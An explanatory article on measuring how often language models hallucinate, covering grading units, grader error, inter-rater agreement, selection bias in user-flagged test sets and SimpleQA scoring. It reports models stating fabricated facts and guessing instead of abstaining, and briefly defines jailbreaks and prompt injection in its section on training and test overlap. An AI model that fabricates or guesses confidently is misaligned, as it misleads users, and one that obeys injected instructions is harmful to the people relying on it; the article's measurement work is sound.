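# Measuring how often language models hallucinate: automatic grading and human review

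## What a hallucination rate counts

A language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes fluent text whether or not the text is true. A hallucination is content that a model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by the text the model was told to rely on. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's claims, answers or responses that contain such content. Developers publish these rates when they release new models, and anyone who builds a product on a model may need to measure one. The word "hallucination" is a loose metaphor. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it to mean plausible falsehoods and note that the error differs fundamentally from anything in human perception.

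### Closed-domain and open-domain tasks

The definition has two parts because people give models two kinds of tasks. In a closed-domain task, the model must use only the text it is given. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a newspaper article about a warehouse fire, and the article doesn't give a cause. If the model writes that faulty wiring started the fire, that is a closed-domain hallucination, and a checker can find it using only the article and the summary.

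In an open-domain task, a model answers questions about the world without a fixed source text. For example, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The prompt doesn't contain the correct date, so a checker has to look it up elsewhere.

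The two labels appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied GPT-4 in March 2023. Research papers often use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" instead, but these terms don't correspond exactly to the two kinds of task. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt, as when a model miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, defines extrinsic hallucination by the training data alone. By that definition, a model has not hallucinated if it repeats something that was true at training time but is false today.

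There is a theoretical case for judging answers against a model's training data, since a model that accurately reproduces outdated data has not fabricated anything. But outsiders can rarely inspect that data, and a user who asks who runs a ministry wants the current minister. For an open-domain rate, it is more practical to check answers against the facts as of a stated date.

### True, but not in the source

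A claim is faithful if a given text or reference answer supports it, and factually correct if it is true, whether or not the reference supports it. Claims meet one standard but not the other more often than one might expect.

What counts as a hallucination depends on whether graders check a summary against its source or against the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) discusses a machine-written summary that included the year "2016" and a "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", neither of which appeared in the source document. The year was right, but the MP does not exist. A check against the source, or faithfulness check, counts both as hallucinations, while a check against the world counts only the MP. If an article gives a wrong date and the summary copies it, only the check against the world counts the date as a hallucination.

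This is fairly common in summarisation. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found that much of the content that readers could not infer from the source was consistent with world knowledge, and they thought it could help readers by supplying background. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also accepts that such additions could improve a summary. The 2020 paper goes further and defends them, provided that the resulting summary is factual given the document and relevant background knowledge.

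Whether it is acceptable for a model to add a true fact that the source doesn't contain depends on what the user asked for. Someone trying to understand a news story may welcome a year that the article left out. But when someone wants to know what a contract contains, a true addition is still a defect, because they can't tell which sentences came from the contract and which from the model's memory. If the prompt restricted the model to the text, an unsupported statement counts as a hallucination even when it is true.

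The choice of definition also affects what the checker needs. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) cites the argument that checking factuality requires an outside authority, while checking against the supplied evidence requires only that evidence. The paper groups existing benchmarks by the definition each one uses, and two benchmarks that both report a "hallucination" score can fall into different groups.

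Many open-domain tests compare the model's answer with a reference answer that a person wrote beforehand. Strictly speaking, these tests measure faithfulness to the reference, and they measure factual correctness only as far as the reference is right, complete and up to date.

### How OpenAI measured GPT-4

The GPT-4 card is worth studying as history because OpenAI measured both kinds of hallucination in it. The card has most of the parts of a modern measurement but leaves out most of the numbers a reader would need.

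For closed-domain tasks, OpenAI used both human evaluation and automatic grading by GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 served as a zero-shot classifier, meaning a general language model that labels outputs from instructions alone, with no labelled examples or extra training. For open-domain tasks, OpenAI took real outputs that someone had flagged as not factual, reviewed them, and created what the card calls a "factual" set "where it was possible to do so". It then assessed new model outputs against that set and used the set to help human evaluators. The test therefore presumably left out errors for which nobody could establish the right answer.

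The launch version of GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations, and 29 percentage points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. PC Gamer's *New ChatGPT bot is out, promises to hallucinate less* reported these point differences as "29% better" and "only 19% better", which are easy to misread as relative improvements. OpenAI gave no starting scores in the GPT-4 system card, so readers can't convert the gains into relative improvements. If GPT-3.5 avoided closed-domain hallucinations 40% of the time, a 29-point gain would roughly halve the hallucination rate, from 60% to 31%. If it avoided them 70% of the time, the same gain would cut the rate from 30% to 1%.

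OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives more detail on what is probably the same open-domain result. It also reports a 19-point gain over the latest GPT-3.5, measured as accuracy on nine internal question sets that OpenAI had designed to be adversarial. A perfect score meant that judges found every answer in agreement with an ideal response written by a person. The score therefore measures agreement with reference answers on deliberately difficult questions, not how often GPT-4 was wrong in ordinary use.

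OpenAI's account of the measurement omits the number of prompts, the prompts themselves, the classifier's instructions, and how often the classifier was wrong or disagreed with the human evaluators. The missing sample size alone is a serious gap, because a 19-point difference would have a margin of error of up to about 14 points either way with 100 prompts for each model, but about 4 points with 1,000.

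Another concern is that OpenAI used GPT-4 both to reduce closed-domain hallucinations in training and to detect them in the evaluation. For training, GPT-4 listed the hallucinations in a response, rewrote the response without them, and checked the new version, repeating up to five times. Once GPT-4 found no more hallucinations, OpenAI added the original and the rewrite to the training data as a pair. Training would therefore not remove the kinds of hallucination that GPT-4 tends to overlook, and the evaluation would miss them too. The human evaluations were some protection against this, but OpenAI did not publish their results separately. For open-domain hallucinations, OpenAI also trained on conversations that users had flagged, and it is unclear from the card whether it kept those separate from the test data.

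The gains may still be real. On TruthfulQA, a public test built around common misconceptions, OpenAI gave actual accuracy figures, around 60% after its work on hallucinations and 30% for an earlier version. The direction is believable, but readers have to take the size of the two internal gains on trust.

### Questions, claims and responses

Every rate is a fraction, and the thing in the denominator is its unit. Three are in common use.

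When a hallucination rate is counted per question, each prompt has one short right answer, and the grader marks each reply once as right, wrong or an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer or states that it does not know. OpenAI's web post *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The two models answered about the same share correctly, but o4-mini guessed far more often.

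Longer answers mix true and false statements, so a single mark per answer loses information. A claim-level rate is the fraction of checked claims that are false, after each response has been split into separate checkable claims. A response-level rate is the fraction of responses that contain at least one false claim. The response-level rate is closer to what users experience, since they receive whole responses and may act on a single false claim.

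The GPT-5 system card uses all three units within a few paragraphs and applies the phrase "hallucination rate" to both a share of claims and a share of questions. For gpt-5-thinking, the claim-level rate was 4.5% on prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing on. The question-level rate on SimpleQA, without web access, was 40%. These figures don't conflict, because the prompts and tools differ as well as the unit, but a journalist could report either one as the model's hallucination rate.

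A simple formula links claims to responses. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false and *n* the number of claims in a response, and suppose that errors strike independently. One claim is sound with probability 1 − *p*, all *n* are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and so

response-level rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of claims are false and each response has 10 claims, then 9.6% of responses contain an error (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096). Longer responses are more likely to contain one. At a claim-level rate of 5%, 19% of responses with 4 claims contain an error, compared with 64% of responses with 20 claims. A model can therefore lower its response-level rate by writing less, without making its claims more accurate.

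Real errors are seldom independent. A model that mistakes one person for another will get the birthplace, employer and book titles wrong together. Kalai and colleagues also list "snowballing", where a first error leads to others, among the causes of hallucination identified in earlier work. Such clustering lowers the response-level rate without changing the claim-level rate. Suppose 100 responses make 10 claims each, and 10 of the 1,000 claims are false. The share of responses containing a false claim is 10% if each false claim is in a different response, but 1% if all ten are in the same one. In a more realistic case, a tenth of the prompts are hard, 10% of the claims on those prompts are false, and the model makes no errors elsewhere. The claim-level rate is still 1%, and the response-level rate is 6.5%.

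In OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows a claim-level error rate of 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 7.2 correct claims per response, which implies about 7.5 claims per response in total. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. The chart reports 4.8%. Clustering of errors and variation in response length may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably arises because the claim-level rate includes minor errors, while the response-level rate counts only responses with a major one. The published numbers are not enough to separate these effects.

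The choice of unit also affects comparisons between models. On the same prompts, gpt-5-thinking had a claim-level rate 65% lower than OpenAI's earlier model o3 and a response-level rate 78% lower. Publishing both rates, with the same definition of error, is sensible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes both the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one.

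### When the grader is wrong

Hallucination labels usually come from a grader, a model that labels another model's output as hallucinated or not (many papers call it an "LLM judge"). Graders make two kinds of error, which the counts so far have ignored. A false positive is a sound output that the grader labels as hallucinated, and a false negative is a hallucinated output that it labels as sound. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 claims, of which 100 are actually false.

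| | Claim is hallucinated (100) | Claim is sound (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader labels it hallucinated | 80 correct alarms | 45 false positives |
| Grader passes it as sound | 20 false negatives | 855 correct passes |

Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated outputs that the grader flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The grader flags 125 of the 1,000 outputs in total, so it reports a hallucination rate of 12.5% when the true rate is 10%.

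If the same grader checks a better model, with 10 false claims in 1,000, it catches 8 of them and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 sound claims, for a reported rate of about 5.8%. The true rate has fallen tenfold, but the reported rate has only halved, and roughly six of every seven flagged claims are now sound. As models improve, the reported rate comes to depend mainly on the grader's specificity, because there are many more sound claims it can wrongly flag.

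To calculate sensitivity and specificity, a tester needs labels to treat as the truth, and these normally come from people. Because people disagree, the tester also needs to measure their agreement. The obvious measure is the share of items on which two raters agree, but it makes agreement look too high when errors are rare. Suppose two raters each call 10 of 100 claims false, but only 5 of those claims are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither called false, so their raw agreement is 90%, even though each rater accepts half of the claims that the other calls false.

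Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If both raters had marked 10% of claims at random, they would have both said "false" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of claims and both said "sound" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance alone gives 82%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A grader that passed every claim without reading it would also reach 90% raw agreement with either rater, but its kappa would be 0. A raw percentage is therefore hard to interpret on its own. OpenAI reported 75% agreement between its GPT-5 grader and human checkers, but a reader cannot convert that figure to a kappa without knowing how often each side called a claim false.

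Kappa treats the two labellers as equals, so a high value shows that they agree with each other, but not that they are right. Labellers who share a misconception can agree on the same wrong labels.

### The steps of a measurement

1. **Choose the prompts.** They fix what the rate describes. A sample of ordinary traffic can support a statement about ordinary use. A set of hard questions, or of conversations in which users reported an error, cannot, and OpenAI attaches that warning to its 2026 figures.
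2. **Collect the answers.** Run the model with the settings its users will have, and write down the version and whether it could search the web.
3. **Grade them.** Settle the definition of hallucination and the unit beforehand, then have a model, people or both apply them.
4. **Check the grader against people.** Human labellers judge a sample of the same outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample has to include outputs that the grader passed, or its false negatives will never come to light.
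5. **Correct the rate.** Sensitivity and specificity give an estimate of how far the grader's count lies from the true one, and in which direction.
6. **Report it.** Give the rate with its unit, the number of prompts, the margin of error, the treatment of abstentions, and the grader's own error rates, so that a reader can redo the arithmetic.

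## Choosing test prompts and building sets from flagged errors

A hallucination rate is an average over the prompts that a tester chose, so the same model can have different rates on different sets of prompts. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's prompts ask for facts, and 10% of the responses to them contain an error. The rest ask the chatbot to rewrite emails or fix code, and 1% of those responses contain an error. The rate over all prompts is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. A tester who samples only the factual questions will report 10%, and one who picks the hardest of them might report 40%.

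### Prompts that represent ordinary use

To measure how often users encounter false statements, developers need a random sample of what users actually ask, which they can take from their logs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes doing this for unsafe and deceptive answers. OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, without identifying details, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final answer in each, and labelled the new answers automatically. The same procedure would work for false claims, given a grader that can check facts.

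Such a sample goes out of date as users change what they ask, and a replayed conversation may lack files or search results that the original model had. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI estimated the error from replaying conversations. It replayed GPT-5.5's real conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in actual use. With a perfect replay, the two would match apart from noise. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs 30 times in 100,000 answers might be estimated at 20 or 45.

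Two sets of prompts meant to represent ordinary use can also give different error rates. The news site AIgazine, citing OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, reports that 1.1% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and 7.3% of its responses contained a major error. The earlier GPT-5 card gave 4.5% and 4.8%. If those second-hand figures are right, the first rate fell by about three-quarters and the second rose by about half for the same model. OpenAI presumably changed the prompts, the grader or its definition of an error, so it is safer to compare models within one report than across two.

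Ordinary prompts also make small improvements hard to detect. If an old model errs on 1% of them and a new one on 0.7%, testing each on 1,000 prompts will yield about 10 errors and 7. That difference of 0.3 points has a margin of error of 0.8 points, and reducing the margin to 0.3 takes about 7,200 prompts per model. On harder prompts, where the old model errs 30% of the time, the same proportional improvement gives 300 errors against 210, a difference of 9 points with a margin of about 4.

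### OpenAI's three sets of hard prompts

In August 2026, OpenAI tested two updated models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, on three sets of prompts. It compared them with GPT-5.5 Instant, the ChatGPT model they were replacing.

| Set | Where the prompts come from | Fall in errors, Sol | Fall in errors, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality-heavy | ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts | about 60% | about 30% |
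| User-flagged | Conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error | about 60% | about 30% |
| High-stakes | Difficult medical, legal and financial questions | about 60% | over 60% |

Luna's improvement was twice as large on the high-stakes prompts as on the other two sets, so a single figure for how much less Luna hallucinates would depend on which set the writer picked.

OpenAI warns that the underlying values "do not reflect production prevalence". It chose the prompts to show where a model is most likely to hallucinate and to give researchers a sensitive measure of change over time. The warning also covers the factuality-heavy set, which represents one part of ChatGPT's traffic. Nobody outside OpenAI can convert that set's results into an overall rate without knowing how large that part is.

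The percentage falls don't carry over to ordinary use either. Suppose hard prompts make up 5% of traffic and a new model cuts the error rate on them from 40% to 16%, a fall of 60%. If the rate on all other prompts stays at 1%, the overall rate goes from 2.95% to 1.75%, a fall of 41%. If the model had got worse on the other prompts, the hard set would not have shown it.

The model chosen for comparison matters as much as the prompts. In July, OpenAI compared an earlier version of Sol with GPT-5.5, the reasoning model, and found that Sol made only slightly fewer errors on flagged conversations. The August figure of 60% comes from a comparison with GPT-5.5 Instant. Both results can be true, but reporting only one in a headline will mislead readers.

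OpenAI had used the same three categories in May, when it replaced GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on all three, with the largest on high-stakes prompts. Techyes (2026), carrying a report from The Verge, gives OpenAI's figures as 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. The 37.3% fall can be combined with the later 60% fall only if OpenAI kept the prompts and the grader fixed between May and August and measured both falls in claims, which it doesn't claim to have done. Under those conditions, 0.627 × 0.40 = 25% of the original errors would remain.

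### How to build a flagged set

A flagged set is a test set built from conversations in which a user reported a factual error. The method dates at least to GPT-4. For example, a user might ask when a town's library opened, get the answer 1932, and object that it was 1923.

1. Collect the reports. Save the conversation, the date, the model version, whether it could search the web, and the exact claim that the user disputed. A thumbs-down alone isn't enough, because the user may have disliked the tone. If 200 people report the same error, keep one copy, or that error will dominate the set.
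2. Remove personal data, then check that the question still makes sense and has the same answer. If the clean-up replaces the name of the town, 1923 may no longer be right.
3. Review the flag. Someone other than the user looks up the opening date and decides whether the model was wrong, the user was wrong, or the evidence doesn't settle it.
4. Write down the correct fact with its evidence. Here that means "1923", a link to the library's records, the date of the check, and any other acceptable answer, such as 1924 if the building opened to the public a year after the ceremony.
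5. Drop the cases that nobody can settle, and publish how many there were. This tilts the set towards facts that are easy to look up, so a reader needs to know whether the tester dropped 2% of the reports or 40%.
6. Rerun every model on the prompt, including the one that made the error. Cut the conversation off before the disputed answer, because a model that sees "1932" followed by a complaint has a strong hint. Use the same settings for each model and repeat each prompt several times.

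The second step can itself cause errors. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a separate test on ordinary prompts suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspected that its removal of personal data was producing false positives, possibly more for one model than for the other, and promised to investigate. The explanation is plausible, since a grader given an altered name may treat a correct statement about the original person as invented. But until someone checks it, the difference between the models may be real.

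In describing its 2026 flagged sets, OpenAI mentions the user reports and the removal of personal data, but not a review of whether the users were right. It may see less need for one because its grader can search the web to check each new answer.

### Any error, or the same error again

OpenAI's recent system cards report two metrics for new answers to flagged prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) defines the first as how often the model makes any error, which is a response-level hallucination rate. The second is how often the model reproduces the specific error that the user flagged.

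In the library example, a new model might answer that the library opened in 1923 and that a local brewer paid for it. If the brewer is made up, the response fails the first test and passes the second.

The any-error metric is closer to what a user cares about, since an answer with a new mistake in place of the old one is still wrong. But it requires the grader to check the whole response, and a longer response has more chances to fail. Checking only for a repeat of the original error is easier, because the reviewer has already written down the error and the correct fact, and response length affects the result much less. However, this check only catches mistakes an earlier model made, so a model with entirely different mistakes would get a perfect score.

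A model's overall error rate and the rate at which it repeats flagged errors can change separately. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. In an invented example with 100 flagged prompts, the old model errs on 50 and repeats the flagged error on 30 of those, while the new model errs on 47 and repeats the flagged error on 10. Responses containing only other errors therefore rise from 20 to 37. A tester who counted only the repeats would report a fall of two-thirds, while users would see almost as many faulty answers as before.

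OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had substantially fewer factual errors and significantly fewer repeats than GPT-5.6 Sol. Improvement on both metrics is better evidence than improvement on either alone. The gains were largest when the models had very little time to reason before answering, so a user who runs Astra at a high reasoning setting should expect a smaller difference.

### Why claims can improve more than responses

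When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it compared the model with GPT-5.2 on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. It reported that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI didn't explain the gap in its announcement.

GPT-5.4 may have made more claims per response. When errors are rare, the response-level error rate is roughly the claim-level rate times the number of claims. A claim-level rate at 67% of its old value and a response-level rate at 82% would then imply 22% more claims per response (0.82 / 0.67 = 1.22). OpenAI gives this explanation for the next model, GPT-5.5, where the gap between the two improvements was wider. GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, and its responses contained an error 3% less often.

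GPT-5.5's claims could literally be 23% more likely to be correct only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since 81% × 1.23 is about 100%. That could be true on hard prompts, but OpenAI more likely meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false, the measure used in the GPT-5.4 announcement. In that case, if errors are rare, GPT-5.5 would have made about 26% more claims per response than GPT-5.4.

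The evidence on whether GPT-5.4 writes longer answers than GPT-5.2 is contradictory. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, OpenAI first reported that answers averaged 3,311 characters for GPT-5.4 and 2,676 for GPT-5.2. A month later, using an updated version of the test, OpenAI reported 2,275 characters for GPT-5.4 and 2,645 for GPT-5.2. Neither comparison used the flagged prompts.

The gap could also appear with no change in length, because the response-level rate cannot exceed 100%. If each response makes 15 claims, errors are independent, and 10% of claims are false, then 79% of responses contain at least one error. If the claim-level rate falls by a third, to 6.7%, then 65% of responses still contain at least one error, so the response-level rate falls by only 19%. This gap is more likely on flagged prompts than on ordinary ones, because their starting error rates are higher.

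Or the model may have improved most on its worst answers. If 40 of 100 old responses contained 100 false claims between them, and 33 of 100 new responses contained 67, the drops would roughly match both of OpenAI's percentages. The average faulty response would then have about two false claims, down from two and a half. To tell these explanations apart, a reader would need both starting rates and the average number of claims per response for each model.

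### When one model's failures choose the test

A more serious difficulty with flagged sets is that their prompts were chosen because a particular model got them wrong. For example, models A and B might each always fail on a particular 10% of 10,000 prompts, with the two groups of failures independent of each other. The models would be equally good over all the prompts.

Now suppose users talk only to A and report every error. The flagged set consists of the 1,000 prompts on which A fails. B fails on about 100 of them, because it fails on 10% of any group of prompts chosen without regard to B. The measured error rates are 100% for A and about 10% for B, so the developer can announce that B hallucinates 90% less than A, even though B is no improvement.

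Real models share training data and therefore share many mistakes, which reduces the bias. But if B failed on half of A's failures, it would score 50%, and its error rate would still appear to be half of A's even though the two models are equally good.

The result is different if the errors are random. Suppose A and B each have a 10% chance of error on every prompt, every time. One pass of A through the 10,000 prompts again produces about 1,000 flagged errors. If the tester compares A's stored answers with new ones from B, the rates are again 100% and 10%. But if the tester reruns A, it errs on only 10% of the set, the same as B, and the bias is gone. The flagged prompts were ones where A happened to err, and they are no more likely than the others to make it err again. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a paper on leaderboards for language models, describes the reverse case, in which sorting models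 by score selects favourable noise along with ability, even when the test questions are uncontaminated.

Most models have both kinds of error. If half of A's 1,000 flagged errors come from permanent weak spots and half from chance, rerunning A gives an error rate of about 53%, while B's is still 10%. Rerunning removes only the part of the bias that came from chance.

One formula covers all of these cases. Let *a* be the chance that A errs on a given prompt and *b* the chance that B does, and write "mean" for the average over all prompts. Prompts enter A's flagged set in proportion to *a*, so the expected rates on that set are

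A, rerun: mean(*a*²) / mean(*a*)

B: mean(*a* × *b*) / mean(*a*).

If A always fails on some prompts and never on the others, *a* is always 0 or 1, so *a*² equals *a* and A's error rate on its own flagged set is 100%. If A's errors are purely random, *a* is 0.1 on every prompt and the rate is 0.01 / 0.1 = 10%. The more unevenly A's errors are spread over the prompts, the higher this rate is.

Experiments on much older models provide evidence of this kind of bias. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models to filter four test sets, removing the examples that simple classifiers could solve using that model's internal representations. Filtering with strong models made the tests harder for nearly all the models. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between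 80% and 90% on the full set, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the models' ranking depended on which one did the filtering, and a model did especially badly on a set filtered by a model with the same pretrained base. These were classification tasks, so the sizes of the effects don't carry over to chatbots, but the mechanism is the same.

OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its tests of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that two older models did worse on a fixed set of attacks and calls this expected, because the attacks were designed to beat earlier models.

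In *GPT 5.5: The System Card* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz applied the objection to flagged conversations. He argued that testing on existing failures should in theory give any new model a small edge, and he was unsure whether GPT-5.5's result represented a general improvement. His doubt is reasonable because the gain was only 3% at the response level, which even a small edge could explain.

The August results are harder to dismiss on these grounds. If selection were producing most of the improvement, errors should have fallen much further on the flagged set than on the factuality-heavy set, whose prompts weren't chosen from user reports. But for both Sol and Luna, errors fell about as much on one set as on the other. One possible reason is that the flags came from models older than GPT-5.5 Instant, which would make the flagged set no more tailored to the baseline's failures than to its replacement's,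 but OpenAI doesn't say which models the flags came from.

### Making the comparison fair

The simplest remedy is to run a random sample of ordinary prompts alongside the flagged set. In the example with permanent weak spots, A and B would both score 10% on the random sample, so the tester would know that the 90% improvement came from how the flagged prompts were selected. The random sample has to be large, for the reasons above, but it can expose a bias of that size without being large enough to detect small changes.

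Pooling flags from several models also helps. A's and B's failures together cover 1,900 prompts (1,000 + 1,000, less the 100 they share), and each model fails on 1,000 of them, or 53%. This makes the comparison between A and B fair, but not a comparison with a third model, C, that contributed no flags. C could be exactly as good as the other two and still fail on only 10% of the prompts. A model that hasn't launched is usually in C's position, because it has no users to report its errors. The pool also has to draw on comparable amounts of use of each model, or the most popular one will supply most of the failures.

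The best correction is to run each model on the other's flagged set, which becomes possible after launch, once users start flagging the new model's errors. Suppose A fails on 10% of all prompts, B on 5%, and both on 2%. B then fails on 2 / 10 = 20% of A's set, and A fails on 2 / 5 = 40% of B's set. The ratio of these results, 20 to 40, equals the ratio of the true rates, 5 to 10. This follows from the formula above, because mean(*a* × *b*) appears in both results and cancels. The method works for both permanent and random errors, and for any nonzero overlap between the models' failures. It assumes that users bring both models the same kinds of prompts and report the same share of errors from each.

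### Errors users miss, and flags that are wrong

Users can report only the errors they notice. Someone who asks about their home town will spot a wrong date, but someone who asks about a drug's side effects usually doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and users report 10% of the obvious ones and 1% of the subtle ones. On average, users would report 6 obvious errors and 0.4 subtle ones, so obvious errors would make up 94% of the flagged set. A new model that fixes every obvious error and no subtle ones would cut errors by 94% on that set, but by only 60% across all 100 errors.

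To find errors that users miss, the tester needs prompts chosen without regard to what users noticed, and a grader or an expert to check the answers, because more flags from the same users won't solve this problem. OpenAI's high-stakes set serves this purpose in medicine, law and finance, where an unnoticed mistake can do the most harm.

Some flags are wrong. A user who believes a popular misconception, for example, may report a model for contradicting it. If a competent grader looks for any error in the new answer, a mistaken flag only adds an ordinary prompt to the set. But if the grader checks whether the new answer repeats the flagged claim, a mistaken flag turns a correct answer into a failure. Suppose 200 of 1,000 flags are mistaken and no one reviews them. A flawless model that restates the truth on those 200 prompts gets a repeat rate of 20%, while a model that avoids the disputed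 facts gets a better score.

Review reduces the problem, but even careful reviewers disagree about some facts, and these tend to accumulate in tests built from failures. Phang and colleagues found that their filtered sets contained disproportionately many examples on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended heavily on the most contentious labels. A tester can guard against this by reporting results both for the whole set and for only the prompts on which all reviewers agreed.

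Recorded answers can also go out of date. Suppose a user reported in March that a model named the wrong minister, and the reviewer recorded the right one. If that minister resigns in June, a grader that relies on the recorded answer will then penalise a model for being up to date. A grader that searches the web can penalise a correct answer when the user wanted the facts as of an earlier date given in the conversation. Testers should record when each answer was last checked, and either recheck it before every run or remove questions whose answers change.

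An ageing test set can also favour new models. Many flagged answers were out of date because the old model's training data ended too early. A new model with more recent data will answer those prompts correctly even if it is just as likely to fabricate answers. Users benefit from the fresher data, but the advantage shrinks as the model gets older, so testers should count outdated answers separately from fabricated ones.

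### Training on flagged conversations

Conversations with reported errors are useful for training as well as testing. For GPT-4, OpenAI used flagged data to train reward models, which score a model's answers during training to steer what it learns. If the same conversations appear in the test, the model may have learned those particular answers, and its score will be a poor measure of its accuracy on new questions.

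Training and test sets can overlap even when they share no prompts, because many users report the same misconception in different words. Even without such near-duplicates, training on flagged conversations improves a model on the kinds of error that users notice and report, which are the same kinds that a flagged test set measures. The model could improve on that test and stay the same on everything else.

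OpenAI disclosed this kind of problem in March 2026 for two tests of prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions in a document or web page to take control of a model. Both tests came from the same data as the training examples, so OpenAI wrote that they didn't represent the model's ability to handle new attacks. OpenAI's August card lists information provided by users among the sources of training data, but in describing the flagged conversations, OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept them out of training.

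The jailbreak tests in the Astra card use a better design. OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data. A developer could do something similar with flagged conversations by training on reports received before a cutoff date and testing only on later ones, after removing any that concern an error already in the training data. The later reports also need to come from more than one model, or the selection bias will return.

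## Grading short answers, and how to count "I don't know"

In the simplest open-domain test, each short question has one agreed answer, so the grader only has to compare the reply with that answer. Measuring hallucination this way takes little work, but testers disagree about how to count replies that don't commit to an answer. Two testers can therefore report hallucination rates of 40% and 89% from the same set of graded replies.

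### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Human annotators wrote the questions under strict rules, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Each question needed a single answer that wouldn't change, so annotators asked "which city" instead of "where", and named the season when they asked about a television character's partner. They had to link to a web page that supported the answer. They also saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong.

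A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI dropped a question if the two answers disagreed or if all the supporting pages came from one website. According to Wei and colleagues, people wrote the questions, and ChatGPT only flagged rule violations and tidied the grammar, although *HalluLens* describes the questions as model-written.

To estimate how many faulty questions remained, OpenAI had a third annotator answer 1,000 questions from the set. The ChatGPT grader marked 56 of those answers wrong, and the researchers reviewed each one. In 15 cases the grader had marked a correct answer wrong. In 13 the annotator had given an incomplete answer or misread a source. The other 28 revealed faults in the questions, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. OpenAI therefore puts the error rate of the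 set at about 3%, assuming that the grader never marked a wrong answer correct. That hardly matters for a model that gets 40% right, but a model that answered every sound question correctly would still appear to hallucinate on up to 3% of the set.

SimpleQA has the same selection problem as a flagged set, because annotators kept questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. As a check, Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and GPT-4o got 38.2%, so the questions are hard for other companies' models too. The comparison may still be unfair to GPT-4o, which might have done better if the questions hadn't been selected using its predecessors' errors.

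### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

The SimpleQA grader is a ChatGPT model that reads the question, the reference answer and the reply. For a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply is correct if it names him and doesn't contradict the reference answer. A reply that names Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, even if it also names Weghorst and adds that it isn't sure about van Dijk. "I don't know" and advice to look the answer up online both count as not attempted.

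Hedging doesn't change the grade of a reply that commits to one answer. A model asked to name Barack Obama's children gets full credit for replying "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure", and a wrong name is still incorrect if it is hedged. The "not attempted" grade covers plain refusals and replies too vague to check. If the reference answer is 120,000 citations, "around 100k" counts as not attempted, while "100k" is incorrect.

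OpenAI did not formally study this grader, but its researchers read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two. That low error rate is plausible because the task is mostly matching names and dates.

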